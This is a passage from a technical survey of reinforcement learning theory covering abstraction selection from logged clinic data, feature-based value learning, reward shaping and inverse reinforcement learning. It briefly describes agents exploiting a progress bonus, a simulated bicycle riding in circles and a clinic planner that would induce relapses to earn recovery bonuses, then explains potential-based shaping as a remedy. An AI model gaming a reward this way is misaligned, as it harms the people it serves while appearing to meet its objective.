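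In the example with 10 and 1,000 states, ComparePair guarantees a loss of at most about 640 at 49 million transitions. The guarantee would be 30 for a designer who knew the errors and could compare the bounds directly. ComparePair also switches to the fine abstraction later than that designer would. Apart from chance variation, the change in step 4 cannot exceed the coarse abstraction's Appr of 0.14, and the threshold falls to that level only after about 250 million transitions. Jiang and colleagues write that the test switches at almost the same point as the better bound, "in the appropriate technical sense". That sense concerns the guaranteed loss, and the amount of data at the two points can differ several times over.

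The guarantee still improves on earlier results, because it holds for a finite log when neither abstraction is perfect. It also does not depend on the size of the fine abstraction if the coarse one is good enough. The paper has no experiments, so it does not show how ComparePair performs with realistic amounts of data.

For a clinic's log, ComparePair's main weakness is that its threshold depends on n, the count for the least common pair of fine state and action. One rare pair therefore makes the test less sensitive for all the others. If the doctors never gave intensive treatment to patients with poor kidney function, n is zero, the threshold is infinite and ComparePair always chooses the coarse abstraction. The merged recovery chance is then 0.9, because only patients with good kidney function contributed to it, so the planner prescribes intensive treatment to every unwell patient, including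 those for whom it is the wrong choice. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every original state and action has some chance of appearing in the data. A designer who cannot rely on that assumption should check the counts before merging.

### Longer lists of candidates

With more than two candidates, the designer can run ComparePair repeatedly, starting with the coarsest abstraction and the next finer one. The winner of each comparison is then compared with the next abstraction on the list, until the list ends. With m candidates, each comparison uses 2δ/m² in place of δ, so that all of them are reliable together. For a list of fixed length, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss stays within a factor polynomial in 1/(1−γ) of the best candidate's bound.

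The candidates must be nested, meaning that each one only splits groups of the one before. Without nesting, neither model can serve as a reference for the other. Suppose one abstraction ignores age and another ignores kidney function. If they produce different values, the difference could be due to an error in either. Nesting severely restricts feature selection. The clinic's four extra features (blood pressure, kidney function, age and missed doses) give 16 possible subsets, but a nested list that adds one feature at a time contains only five of them. The expert has to decide the order, and so has already made much of the choice.

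The proof also requires the search to run from coarse to fine. After each comparison, the proof guarantees that the winner's action values are accurate, but not that its rewards and transition probabilities are. An abstraction can have accurate values despite an inaccurate model if the model's errors happen not to affect them. Accurate values are enough if the winner is the coarser abstraction in the next comparison, as it always is in a coarse-to-fine search. In a fine-to-coarse search, the winner would be the finer one, and the proof would need its model to be accurate too. Such a search may still perform well, but this proof doesn't cover it.

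A 2011 method by Amir-massoud Farahmand and Csaba Szepesvári does not require the candidates to be nested, but its guarantee depends on a separate regression that itself needs a good representation.

### Other statistical tests

Jong and Stone had used hypothesis tests to find abstractions ten years earlier, but their aim was to learn from one solved task which features an agent could ignore in similar tasks. Their test checks whether one action is best for every value of a feature. It has to allow for ties, because two equally good actions will rarely have equal estimates. In one of their runs, two actions with a true value of 3 had estimates of 3.00 and 2.60. A naive comparison of such estimates may make a feature seem to matter when it does not.

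They tried the test on Taxi, a standard problem with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to one of four places. They ran Q-learning 25 times and applied the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which checks whether one action's estimates are consistently higher than another's across the runs. The method correctly found that the destination matters only when the passenger is in the taxi. It also produced the incorrect rule that a taxi in the rightmost column with a passenger aboard can ignore its vertical position. Going left is usually the best action there, but not if the passenger wants to go to the upper right corner.

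Each run took about 75,000 steps, so the test used almost 1.9 million steps to simplify a 500-state problem. An alternative that needs less data estimates a distribution over possible models from a single run, samples models from that distribution and solves each one. Testing features one at a time is also risky if the log contains two copies of an important measurement. Each copy is irrelevant as long as the other remains, but the agent needs one of them.

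Jong and Stone knew that states with the same best action cannot always be merged safely, so they added a safeguard. The agent keeps the full state description and gains extra actions, each of which lets it ignore a particular feature for a while. If ignoring the feature is harmful in some state, the agent learns not to use that action there. On larger Taxi grids with random obstacles, agents converged much faster with these extra actions than without them. But an agent learns that an action is harmful by trying it, so the safeguard is of little use to a designer who has only logged data.

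Hallak, Di-Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Model Selection in Markovian Processes*, studied a problem closer to the clinic's. They start from a fixed log and a list of nested models, and test whether the states that a coarser model merges have the same rewards and transition probabilities in the finer one. If so, the extra detail is unnecessary. They prove that their method finds the correct model as the log grows, provided that the list contains it.

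This guarantee gives little help with a finite log. The designer has to set a tolerance for differences between states, and the theorem requires only that it shrink to zero more slowly than 1/√T, where T is the number of records. Both T^(−1/4) and five times T^(−1/4) qualify, but with 10,000 records they allow differences of 0.1 and 0.5 in a probability. ComparePair avoids this choice because the log and δ determine its threshold. It also tests for equal action values, a weaker condition than equal rewards and transitions, so it can keep more states merged. However, Hallak and colleagues extended their method to non-nested lists, still assuming that one candidate is correct.

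They also explain why a designer can't just use standard statistical criteria such as AIC and BIC, which favor models that make the data likely and penalize those with many parameters. Models with different states predict different sets of events, so their likelihoods are not comparable. Suppose a process has three states, a, b and c, and moves at each step to one of the other two with equal probability. State a gives a reward of 0, and the others give 1. Under the correct model, a sequence of T steps has a probability of about 0.5^T, because each transition is a coin toss and the rewards are then certain. A one-state model has no transitions to predict and treats the rewards as random, with a 0 one third of the time, so the sequence has a probability of about 0.53^T. After 100 steps, the wrong model looks almost 300 times as likely as the right one, although it allows two rewards of 0 in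 a row, which never happens. The penalties can't correct this, because they grow too slowly and count against the larger model anyway.

As a remedy, Hallak and colleagues propose scoring each model by how well it predicts the reward some number of steps ahead, with a penalty for the number of states. In simulations with 20 true states, this score worked best of the criteria they tried. They also used data from a charity's mailing campaigns, in which the charity decides whether to send somebody a request for a donation. All the criteria selected about 60 states. As the number of states grew further, the model's estimate of its policy's value levelled off, while the value on other people's records reached a maximum and then fell significantly. The bound of Jiang and colleagues predicts this pattern, since a finer representation leaves fewer records for each state.

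The data can also help decide how much of a patient's history the state should include. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) tests whether the present observation is enough to predict what happens next, then whether adding the previous visit is enough, and so on. The procedure stops at the first length of history that the test does not reject. If the test rejects every length up to a set limit, the analyst concludes that part of the state is hidden. With a short log, the test may fail to reject a history that is too short, just as ComparePair may keep a harmful merge.

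An agent that can still interact with its environment may not need to know how good an abstraction is. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) analyses optimistic algorithms, which favour actions whose value is still uncertain, when they are run unchanged on the merged states. The approximation error adds to the agent's regret, but the agent does not have to know the size of that error.

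### When the representation is a learned feature map

In large problems, designers usually train a neural network to turn each state into a list of numbers, called features, and estimate values from these. Two states with similar features can then have similar value estimates without being merged completely. An abstraction is a special case, with one feature per group that equals 1 for states in the group and 0 for all others. Much of the theory for abstractions does not apply to features in general.

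Jiang and Xie explain that abstractions have guarantees under realizability alone, the assumption that the candidate class contains the true value function. The reason comes from a 1995 result by Geoffrey Gordon. To fit values to an abstraction, the learner averages within each group, and averaging can't increase the largest error. A Bellman update followed by averaging is therefore still a contraction. This argument bounds the largest error over all groups, so the log must contain enough records of every group.

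With general features, fitting can increase the error. In a standard example, two states have a single feature, equal to 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and the estimated value is w times the feature. Both states lead to the second state, and all rewards are 0. The true values are 0, so w = 0 is exactly right and realizability holds. At γ = 0.9, a Bellman update gives both states a target of 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If the learner gives both states equal weight, the least-squares fit to these targets is

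new w = (1 × 1.8w + 2 × 1.8w) / (1² + 2²) = 1.08w.

The error grows by 8% with every update, so after 50 updates it is 47 times as large. If the learner merged the two states, each update would instead reduce the error by 10%.

Theorists usually rule out such failures by assuming Bellman completeness, which requires the update of every function in the class to be in the class too. The example violates this assumption because the update gives both states the same value, while every nonzero function in the class gives the second state twice the value of the first. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a designer can rarely verify completeness in advance. For linear functions, theorists can instead assume that the class contains the value function of every policy, but *A Tutorial* (2025) shows that neither assumption implies the other.

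Completeness also undermines the usual way of choosing between a small class and a large one. In supervised learning, enlarging a class keeps everything it could already represent, so the only statistical drawback is more estimation error. But *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function to a class can break completeness. In the two-state example, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the update of zero is zero. Adding the function with values 1 and 2 breaks completeness, because its update is 1.8 in both states and the class does not contain that function. A designer who moves from coarse to fine features can therefore lose a guarantee, even if every class considered contains the true value function.

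In 2020 Simon Du and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that the difficulty is not limited to particular algorithms. When features represent values, models or policies well but not perfectly, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon unless the approximation error is below a certain threshold. The hard problems resemble a long series of choices with a reward at the end of only one path. The features can describe the values of all the paths with a small error, but that error is enough to hide which path has the reward.

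Even with perfect features and completeness, choosing among four candidate functions can require an arbitrarily large amount of logged data if the best action is only slightly better than the next best. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) constructs a family of problems in which one of the four functions is always the true Q\*. The class is Bellman complete, and the log covers everything the optimal policy does, but not everything that other policies might do. The amount of data needed to come within ε of optimal still grows as 1/(εΔ²), where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, this is 10 million, apart from constants, compared with 100 for the usual rate of 1/ε².

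What the features can represent also matters. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) studies agents that learn by imitating an expert. If the features can represent the expert's action values, an agent that can interact with the environment can learn efficiently, while one with only a log needs additional coverage. If the features can represent only the reward, even interaction brings no guarantee based on the complexity of the representation. The paper's lower bound holds even when the class contains a single reward function. The agent then knows the reward but still doesn't know how to act in rare states it hasn't seen, and the reward function contains no information about that.

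## When should an agent be trained on a reward other than the one that counts?

A bonus of five points for each recovery made the clinic's short-sighted planner prescribe the right treatment, even though the clinic doesn't count the bonus when it judges the result. Changing the reward can therefore also help an agent that has a short horizon or a poor model. Suppose the designer knows the objective reward exactly and only has to choose the internal reward, which the agent is trained on.

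### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated this choice as a search. Their starting point was evolution, which favours animals that reproduce, yet animals also find play and exploration rewarding. They defined the optimal reward as the one that gives an agent the highest average fitness across the environments it might face. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the idea to artificial agents, with the designer's objective reward in place of fitness. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes it as

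R\* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) ], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩.

𝓡 is the set of candidate internal rewards, and G(R) is the agent when it uses reward R. The history h is what happens when that agent acts in the environment M, and U(h) is the objective return from h. R\* is the candidate with the highest average objective return. Among bonuses of 0, 3 and 5 points for the clinic's short-sighted planner, the five-point bonus is optimal because only that one leads to the better treatment. If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, R\* does at least as well on average as the objective reward.

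Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 candidate rewards on an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every candidate that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent neglected to eat.

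The search was expensive. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps, so even one lifetime per candidate comes to 243 million steps.

### Why only a limited agent can gain

An agent with unlimited planning and a correct model, given the objective reward, finds the policy with the highest objective return. A different reward could change that policy but not improve it. For example, with γ = 0.9 and the true recovery chance, the clinic's planner already finds the best policy, so no bonus can help it.

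An agent with a short planning horizon, a poor state representation, a wrong model or too little time to learn may miss the best policy when it uses the objective reward. Another reward may bring it closer to that policy. Sorg and colleagues therefore expected the benefit of using another reward to vanish as these limits disappear.

Sorg gives an example in which an agent's lifetime is so short that the best internal reward contradicts the designer's preferences. The agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or carry a worm past some barriers and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. An agent that lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit, so the best internal reward strongly rewards worms and penalizes fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward penalizes worms and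 rewards fish, and the penalty keeps the agent from eating its bait. An agent trained on the objective reward, even with the best constant added to it, earns more from fishing only if it lives for at least about 40,000 steps.

### A planner that cannot see its goal

Sorg varied the planning depth in one experiment. An agent moved through a 3 × 3 grid divided by walls into three corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and after the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The agent learned a model of the grid and planned between 0 and 9 steps ahead. From the worst position, it needed to look 8 steps ahead to reach any reward in its plan, and an agent that planned fewer steps chose its actions there at random.

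The internal reward added a second term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The term is 0 if that was one step ago and 0.9 if it was ten steps ago, so it encourages the agent to search systematically. For each depth, Sorg chose the weights on the two terms using runs of 10,000 steps, then tested them in 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

At planning depth 0 the reward made no difference, because the agent did not plan. From depth 8 onward, the objective reward was already optimal. At the depths in between, the designed reward helped considerably, and at some of them it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

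In a second version, the agent could plan without a depth limit but could see the worm only when standing on it, and its model did not include where it had already looked. With the objective reward, it kept searching the same place and ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate one every 167. With the best internal reward, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions not taken recently, it ate one every 13 steps. An agent that remembered where it had looked ate one every 9. Changing the reward thus made up for most of the performance lost to the poor state representation.

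### Adjusting the reward by gradient

Exhaustive search becomes impractical when the reward has many adjustable parameters. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, proposed a method that adjusts them while the agent acts. The planner scores each action using the current internal reward, and the agent chooses higher-scoring actions more often. Because the scores depend on the parameters, the method can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the agent's choices. It combines this with the objective reward the agent receives, and moves the parameters in the direction that should increase the objective reward.

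In his dissertation, Sorg tested the method in the corridors with a 10% chance that each move would fail, which meant a planner needed to look 7 steps ahead. The internal reward had 324 parameters, one for each pair of observation and action, and started out equal to the objective reward. Averaged over 130 runs of 5,000 steps, the method brought planners with shorter horizons close to the best possible return, but it could not improve the planner with a horizon of 7. A reward with fewer parameters, based on how recently the agent had visited each place, got planners with horizons of 4 to 6 near the optimum sooner, but planners with horizons below 4 levelled off at a lower return.

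Sorg also gave the planner a model with no walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but planners of every depth eventually reached the optimal return. A table of rewards can compensate for any error in the model, because it can make any action look best in any situation. The deeper planners learned more slowly because they relied more on the wrong model.

These results required live interaction, and Sorg tuned the method's step size separately for each horizon, so the 5,000 steps don't include all the interaction the method needed. The theory guarantees only that the method settles at a stable point, which may be a local optimum.

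### When the agent exploits the bonus

Adding a reward for progress can backfire. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It went in circles because each circle included a rewarded stretch.

The clinic's bonus could fail in the same way. Suppose a stable patient can stop treatment and still gives that month a rating of 6, but is unwell at the next visit. With γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 15 points for each recovery, the planner calculates a stable patient's value as 60 if treatment continues and 75.5 if it repeatedly stops treatment and then cures the relapse. It therefore chooses the policy that makes patients ill, whose true value for a stable patient, without the bonus, is only 29. A five-point bonus would be safe, but any bonus above ten would cause the problem, and a designer who does not know the chance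 of recovery cannot calculate that limit.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot create such a loop. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. Each move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over n moves:

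[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the potentials are bounded, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as n grows. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for all policies, so their ranking doesn't change and the optimal policy remains optimal.

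In the clinic example, Φ can be set to 16.67 for a stable patient and 0 for an unwell one. A recovery still adds 15 points, but a relapse now subtracts 16.67 and each visit at which the patient remains stable subtracts 1.67. A relapse followed by recovery at the next visit adds −16.67 + 0.9 × 15 = −3.17. Staying stable for the same two visits adds −1.67 − 0.9 × 1.67, which is also −3.17, so the agent gets no extra bonus from a cycle of relapse and recovery.

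Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change that is not potential-based, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* later characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. The original five-point bonus was not potential-based, so it could change the decision of a planner with γ = 0.5.

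The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but shaping can still affect how an agent learns that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, which speeds up learning if it is good and has to be corrected through experience if it is bad.

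The theorem also applies when a designer has only a log and plans in a model estimated from it, because the telescoping sum does not involve the transition probabilities. A certainty-equivalence planner that solves this model completely will choose the same policy with or without shaping, however bad the model is. Shaping can help such a planner only if something, such as a cut-off in the planning, stops it from solving the whole problem.

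### Shaping a short-horizon planner

If a planner stops after H moves, the final term γᴴΦ(s_H) remains. The planner adds up the rewards from those H moves, then adds this term as an estimate of all later rewards. Chess programs use the same idea when they search a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions.

Suppose an agent is five moves away from a reward of 10, and before each move it can stop and collect 1, which ends the task. With an evaluation discount factor of 0.9, going on is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, but a planner that looks only two moves ahead misses the 10, so it stops and takes the 1. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ, equal to half the true value of each state and zero once the task ends, changes this choice. After two moves the potential is 4.05, and its discounted value, 0.81 × 4.05 = 3.28, is greater than 1, so the planner goes on. The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for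 both options and does not affect the choice.

A guidance discount factor of 0.5 also makes the agent stop, because the distant reward is then worth only 0.625. Ordinary shaping with γ = 0.5 cannot correct this, since it preserves whatever policy is optimal at 0.5. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem by lowering the discount factor and adding a guess of future value to the reward. With h(s) for the guess, called a heuristic, their reward is

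r(s,a) + (γ_eval − γ) × the average of h(s′).

The planner applies the lower discount factor γ to the future rewards it calculates itself, and the heuristic h replaces the value that this lower factor removes. The result is exact at any γ if h is the true optimal value function, and the method reduces to an ordinary guidance discount factor if h is zero.

| Planner | Calculated value of going on | Decision |
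|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, full horizon | 6.56 | go on |
| Two moves ahead | 0.90 | stop |
| Two moves ahead, Φ at half the true values | 3.28 | go on |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.63 | stop |
| γ = 0.5, h at half the true values | 3.59 | go on |
| γ = 0.5, h at 5% of the true values | 0.92 | stop |

In this example, a guess of 7% of the true values would be enough. But if the final reward were 1 instead of 10, stopping would be right, and a planner that kept the old guess at half the true values would wrongly go on.

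In the clinic example, the method can combine the advantages of short and long horizons. One lucky recovery among four patients with poor kidney function misled the planner with γ = 0.9, while the planner with γ = 0.5 withheld intensive treatment from everyone. If a doctor guesses that being stable is worth eight points more than being unwell, the planner with γ = 0.5 prescribes intensive treatment when the estimated chance of recovery is above 0.36. It then correctly treats the patients with a 90% chance, and one lucky recovery in four is not enough for it to prescribe the treatment. However, patients whose true chance lies between 0.17 (the threshold at γ = 0.9) and 0.36 miss a treatment that would help them.

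### What makes a good guess

Cheng and colleagues split the loss into two parts. The regret term measures how far the agent is from the best policy for the altered problem, and the bias term measures the loss from solving an altered problem at all. A lower γ usually makes the regret term easier to reduce with limited data but can increase the bias. If h is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, after adding any constant to h, the bias is at most

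ε(1−γ)² / (1−γ_eval)².

The bound is 25ε for γ = 0.5 and γ_eval = 0.9. It is loose when γ is near γ_eval, because it gives ε at γ = γ_eval, where the true bias is zero. The constant does not matter because only differences between states affect decisions.

The bound requires a good guess in every state, which logged data rarely support. Cheng and colleagues show that the requirement is weaker for a cautious guess. They call h improvable if, in every state, some action's reward plus the discounted guess for the next state is at least the guess for the current state. Any policy's value function is improvable. If h is improvable, the bias depends only on how much h underestimates the values of the states that the optimal policy visits. Pessimistic offline methods can produce such guesses from logs that cover those states, without estimating values well everywhere else.

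The researchers tested their method on simulated robots, using soft actor-critic, a standard deep learning algorithm, and 30 random seeds per setting. On a reaching task with a reward only at the goal, their method reached the best performance much faster than the plain algorithm. On four tasks with frequent rewards, they estimated the heuristic h from recorded trajectories. The method usually learned faster on these tasks, although the gain was small on one, and on another the method may have settled on a worse solution. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic brought no further improvement.

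Potential-based shaping made the plain algorithm worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive, without shortening the algorithm's horizon. The two approaches are closely related in theory, since adding the potential-based term at γ to their reward gives the ordinary shaped reward for γ_eval, still discounted by γ. The theorem guarantees the same optimal policy, but not that a particular algorithm will find it equally easily. Cheng and colleagues also tuned how quickly γ increased during training for each task and heuristic, and the learning curves do not account for this tuning.

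### When a potential is too restrictive

A potential can adjust the value of a short plan only according to where the plan ends, whereas a general reward can depend on every step. Sorg proved that general rewards can produce rankings of plans that no potential can. This difference matters if a planner makes mistakes throughout its search, for example because it tries only a few random continuations.

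Sorg compared general rewards with potentials in the board game Othello, using the same 64 features for both, one for each square. The planner simulated 100 continuations before each move, and the gradient method adjusted its reward over 50,000 games. When the planner looked 2 moves ahead, general rewards were no better than potentials. At 16 moves, general rewards beat every potential tested. At 32 moves, the best general reward and the best potential performed about equally well, perhaps because 100 continuations were too few for such a long search.

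General rewards can therefore help more, but they don't guarantee that the agent can't exploit them. The optimal reward problem offers a different protection. The designer scores the resulting behaviour on the objective reward, and so would reject a bonus that makes patients relapse. This protection is only as reliable as the scoring, which is hard to do from logged data alone.

### How shaping saves exploration

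An agent that can interact with its environment may also use a guess of future value to decide what not to explore. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses this benefit, starting from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. In the worst case, UCBVI has to visit every state to find out whether a reward is there.

The designer supplies a rough value function Ṽ and a factor β such that the true optimal value never exceeds βṼ. The algorithm makes the exploration bonus smaller where Ṽ is low and caps estimated values at βṼ, but it does not add Ṽ to the reward. If the cap for an action is clearly below what the agent can earn otherwise, the agent soon stops taking that action and stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

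Over T episodes of H steps, the main part of their regret bound is, apart from logarithms,

Hβ × (the largest Ṽ) × √(|S_rem||A|T),

where S_rem is the set of states that remain after this pruning. The corresponding bound without shaping has H² in front and counts all the states. If Ṽ rules out 90% of the states, this part of the bound needs only a tenth as many episodes for the same average regret. If βṼ never exceeds a fifth of H, the number falls by another factor of 25. The bound also has a second part, which grows only with the logarithm of T but becomes large when the bad actions are only slightly worse than the good ones.

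The researchers tested the algorithm in mazes. When the agent started at one end of a single corridor, shaping helped relatively little, because there was only one way to go. When it started between two corridors with the goal on one side, shaping helped much more, because the agent could ignore the other side. Limiting the values usually helped more than scaling the bonus. In all these tests, the researchers made Ṽ by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the results show how much a good guess helps but not how hard it is to obtain.

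## How can a reward be chosen when the intended one is not known?

A designer who knows the objective reward can use it to score any horizon, state representation or internal reward. If the clinic's patients had never rated their months, however, the log would show who recovered under which treatment, but not how much a stable month is worth compared with a month of side effects. A planner whose reward penalizes side effects heavily would choose the gentle treatment, and one whose reward penalizes them lightly would choose the intensive treatment. Each policy would score higher under its own planner's reward. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data gathered under another policy, can't determine which policy is better, because it also needs a reward. The missing information has to come from people, through their actions, corrections or stated preferences.

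### What demonstrations reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Suppose the clinic trusts a doctor who gives unwell patients the intensive treatment and stable patients the gentle one. Let b be the monthly benefit of being stable instead of unwell, and c the monthly cost of the intensive treatment's side effects. The patients' ratings would have given b = 2 and c = 3, but the designer doesn't have them. If unwell patients recover with probability p and γ = 0.9, the value equations show that the intensive treatment is best when

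9pb ≥ c.

With p = ½, the doctor's choice implies only that c is at most 4.5b. The true values satisfy this condition, but so does b = 2 with either c = 0 or c = 8.9. It even holds if b and c are both zero, in which case every policy is optimal.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards that fit a demonstrated policy. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy π is optimal if, for every action a,

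(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The condition requires that no other action leads to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it. To choose among the other rewards that do, Ng and Russell suggested taking the one under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. At the clinic, such a rule would assume the smallest penalty for side effects that the designer allows, although the doctor's behaviour gives no evidence that the penalty is that small.

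A designer who only wants to match the expert may not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as stable months and intensive treatments. Two policies with the same discounted average of every feature earn the same reward whatever the weights are. The paper's algorithm can therefore find a policy that performs as well as the expert's without identifying the weights.

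Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of several kinds can reveal about a reward. If an expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes, the demonstrations identify the set of rewards that have exactly the same optimal policies, which is enough to plan in the same environment. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in a known way, because the frequency of each mistake then shows how much reward it loses.

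The same holds when people compare two courses of events. A common model gives the probability of preferring the second as

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards and β sets how reliable the person is. With β = 1, people choose the better option 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 95% of the time if it is better by three. Somebody who never erred would choose it every time in both cases, and so would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible sequences of events, however short, determine the reward of every possible transition. However, they caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

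Even a learned reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the clinic's learned reward wrongly adds 5 points when an unwell patient recovers under intensive treatment and subtracts 5 when the patient does not. If the chance of recovery is one half, the two errors cancel on average, so no demonstration from that environment can reveal them. In a new group with a recovery chance of 0.2, the errors average −3 points per treatment, and the planner withholds a treatment that is better by the patients' own ratings. Skalse and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can give the learned reward any average value wherever the transition probabilities differ. The result requires rewards that can depend on the next state.

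The inferred reward also depends on the horizon that the designer attributes to the expert. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this horizon strongly affects the accuracy of the estimates. If the designer wrongly assumed that the clinic's doctor plans with γ = 0.5, the same prescriptions would imply that c is at most 0.5b, which rules out the true values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that demonstrations under two different known discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, resolve the ambiguity for experts who act with a certain kind of randomness.

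### Corrections over a series of tasks

At the clinic, the agent narrows down the ratio c/b, whose true value is 1.5, by treating groups of patients with different recovery chances. After the demonstration at p = ½, the ratio lies between 0 and 4.5. An agent that guesses the midpoint, 2.25, gives the intensive treatment only if p is at least 0.25. When a group with p = 0.2 arrives, it prescribes the gentle treatment and the doctor corrects it, so the ratio is at most 1.8. The new midpoint is 0.9, so the agent treats the next group, with p = 0.15, intensively. The doctor corrects it again, so the ratio is between 1.35 and 1.8. From then on, the agent makes mistakes only for groups with p between 0.167 and 0.175.

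Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) developed this idea into a general theory in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person has a fixed reward θ\*, unknown to the agent, that assigns each state a number between −1 and 1. Each task t has its own transition probabilities and a known task reward R_t, and the person wants the agent to maximize θ\* + R_t. In their example of a self-driving car, R_t rewards parking, and θ\* covers courtesy to other drivers, which is harder to write down.

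Two versions of θ\* that differ by the same constant in every state lead to the same behaviour in every task, so no set of tasks can distinguish them and the difference doesn't matter. Amin and colleagues therefore fix the reward of one reference state at zero. The known task rewards also reveal the scale of θ\*. The doctor's prescriptions alone determine only the ratio c/b, but a task that adds a known payment for each treatment can show how large c is.

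If the agent can design the tasks, it can find θ\* by binary search. In every state except the reference state, one action stays put forever and the other moves to the reference state, where the total reward is zero. The person stays if θ\*(s) + R_t(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The agent then adjusts R_t(s) to halve the remaining range of possible values for θ\*(s). Each demonstration covers all states at once, so seven demonstrations determine θ\* to within 0.01 in every state, regardless of the number of states. The agent then loses at most 0.02 of reward per step on average in any later task. But the person must make a decision in every state, so with a million states each demonstration would require a million decisions.

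In practice, the agent rarely gets to choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues also consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with one dimension for each of the d unknown rewards, that contains every θ still compatible with the corrections. In each task it takes these steps:

1. Plan as if the centre of the ellipsoid were θ\*, and propose the resulting policy.
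2. If the policy loses no more than ε compared with the best one, the person accepts it and the ellipsoid stays the same.
3. Otherwise, the person demonstrates the best policy, and the agent cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and discards the half that cannot contain θ\*.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible new ellipsoid.

To see why the cut is safe, let x be the list of how often the agent's policy visits each state, discounted and scaled to add up to 1, and let x\* be the same list for the person's policy. The value of a policy is the sum of rewards times visits. The agent's policy was at least as good under the centre c, and the person's is better by more than ε under θ\*:

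(c + R_t)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0 and (θ\* + R_t)·(x\* − x) > ε.

Subtracting one from the other gives (θ\* − c)·(x\* − x) > ε, so θ\* lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. By a standard result on ellipsoids, each correction multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). For d = 10, this is a reduction of at least 4.4%.

The volume cannot shrink forever, because a cut never removes any θ whose entries are all within ε/2 of those of θ\*. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and the last one must still contain a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing the two volumes gives

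number of corrections ≤ 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε).

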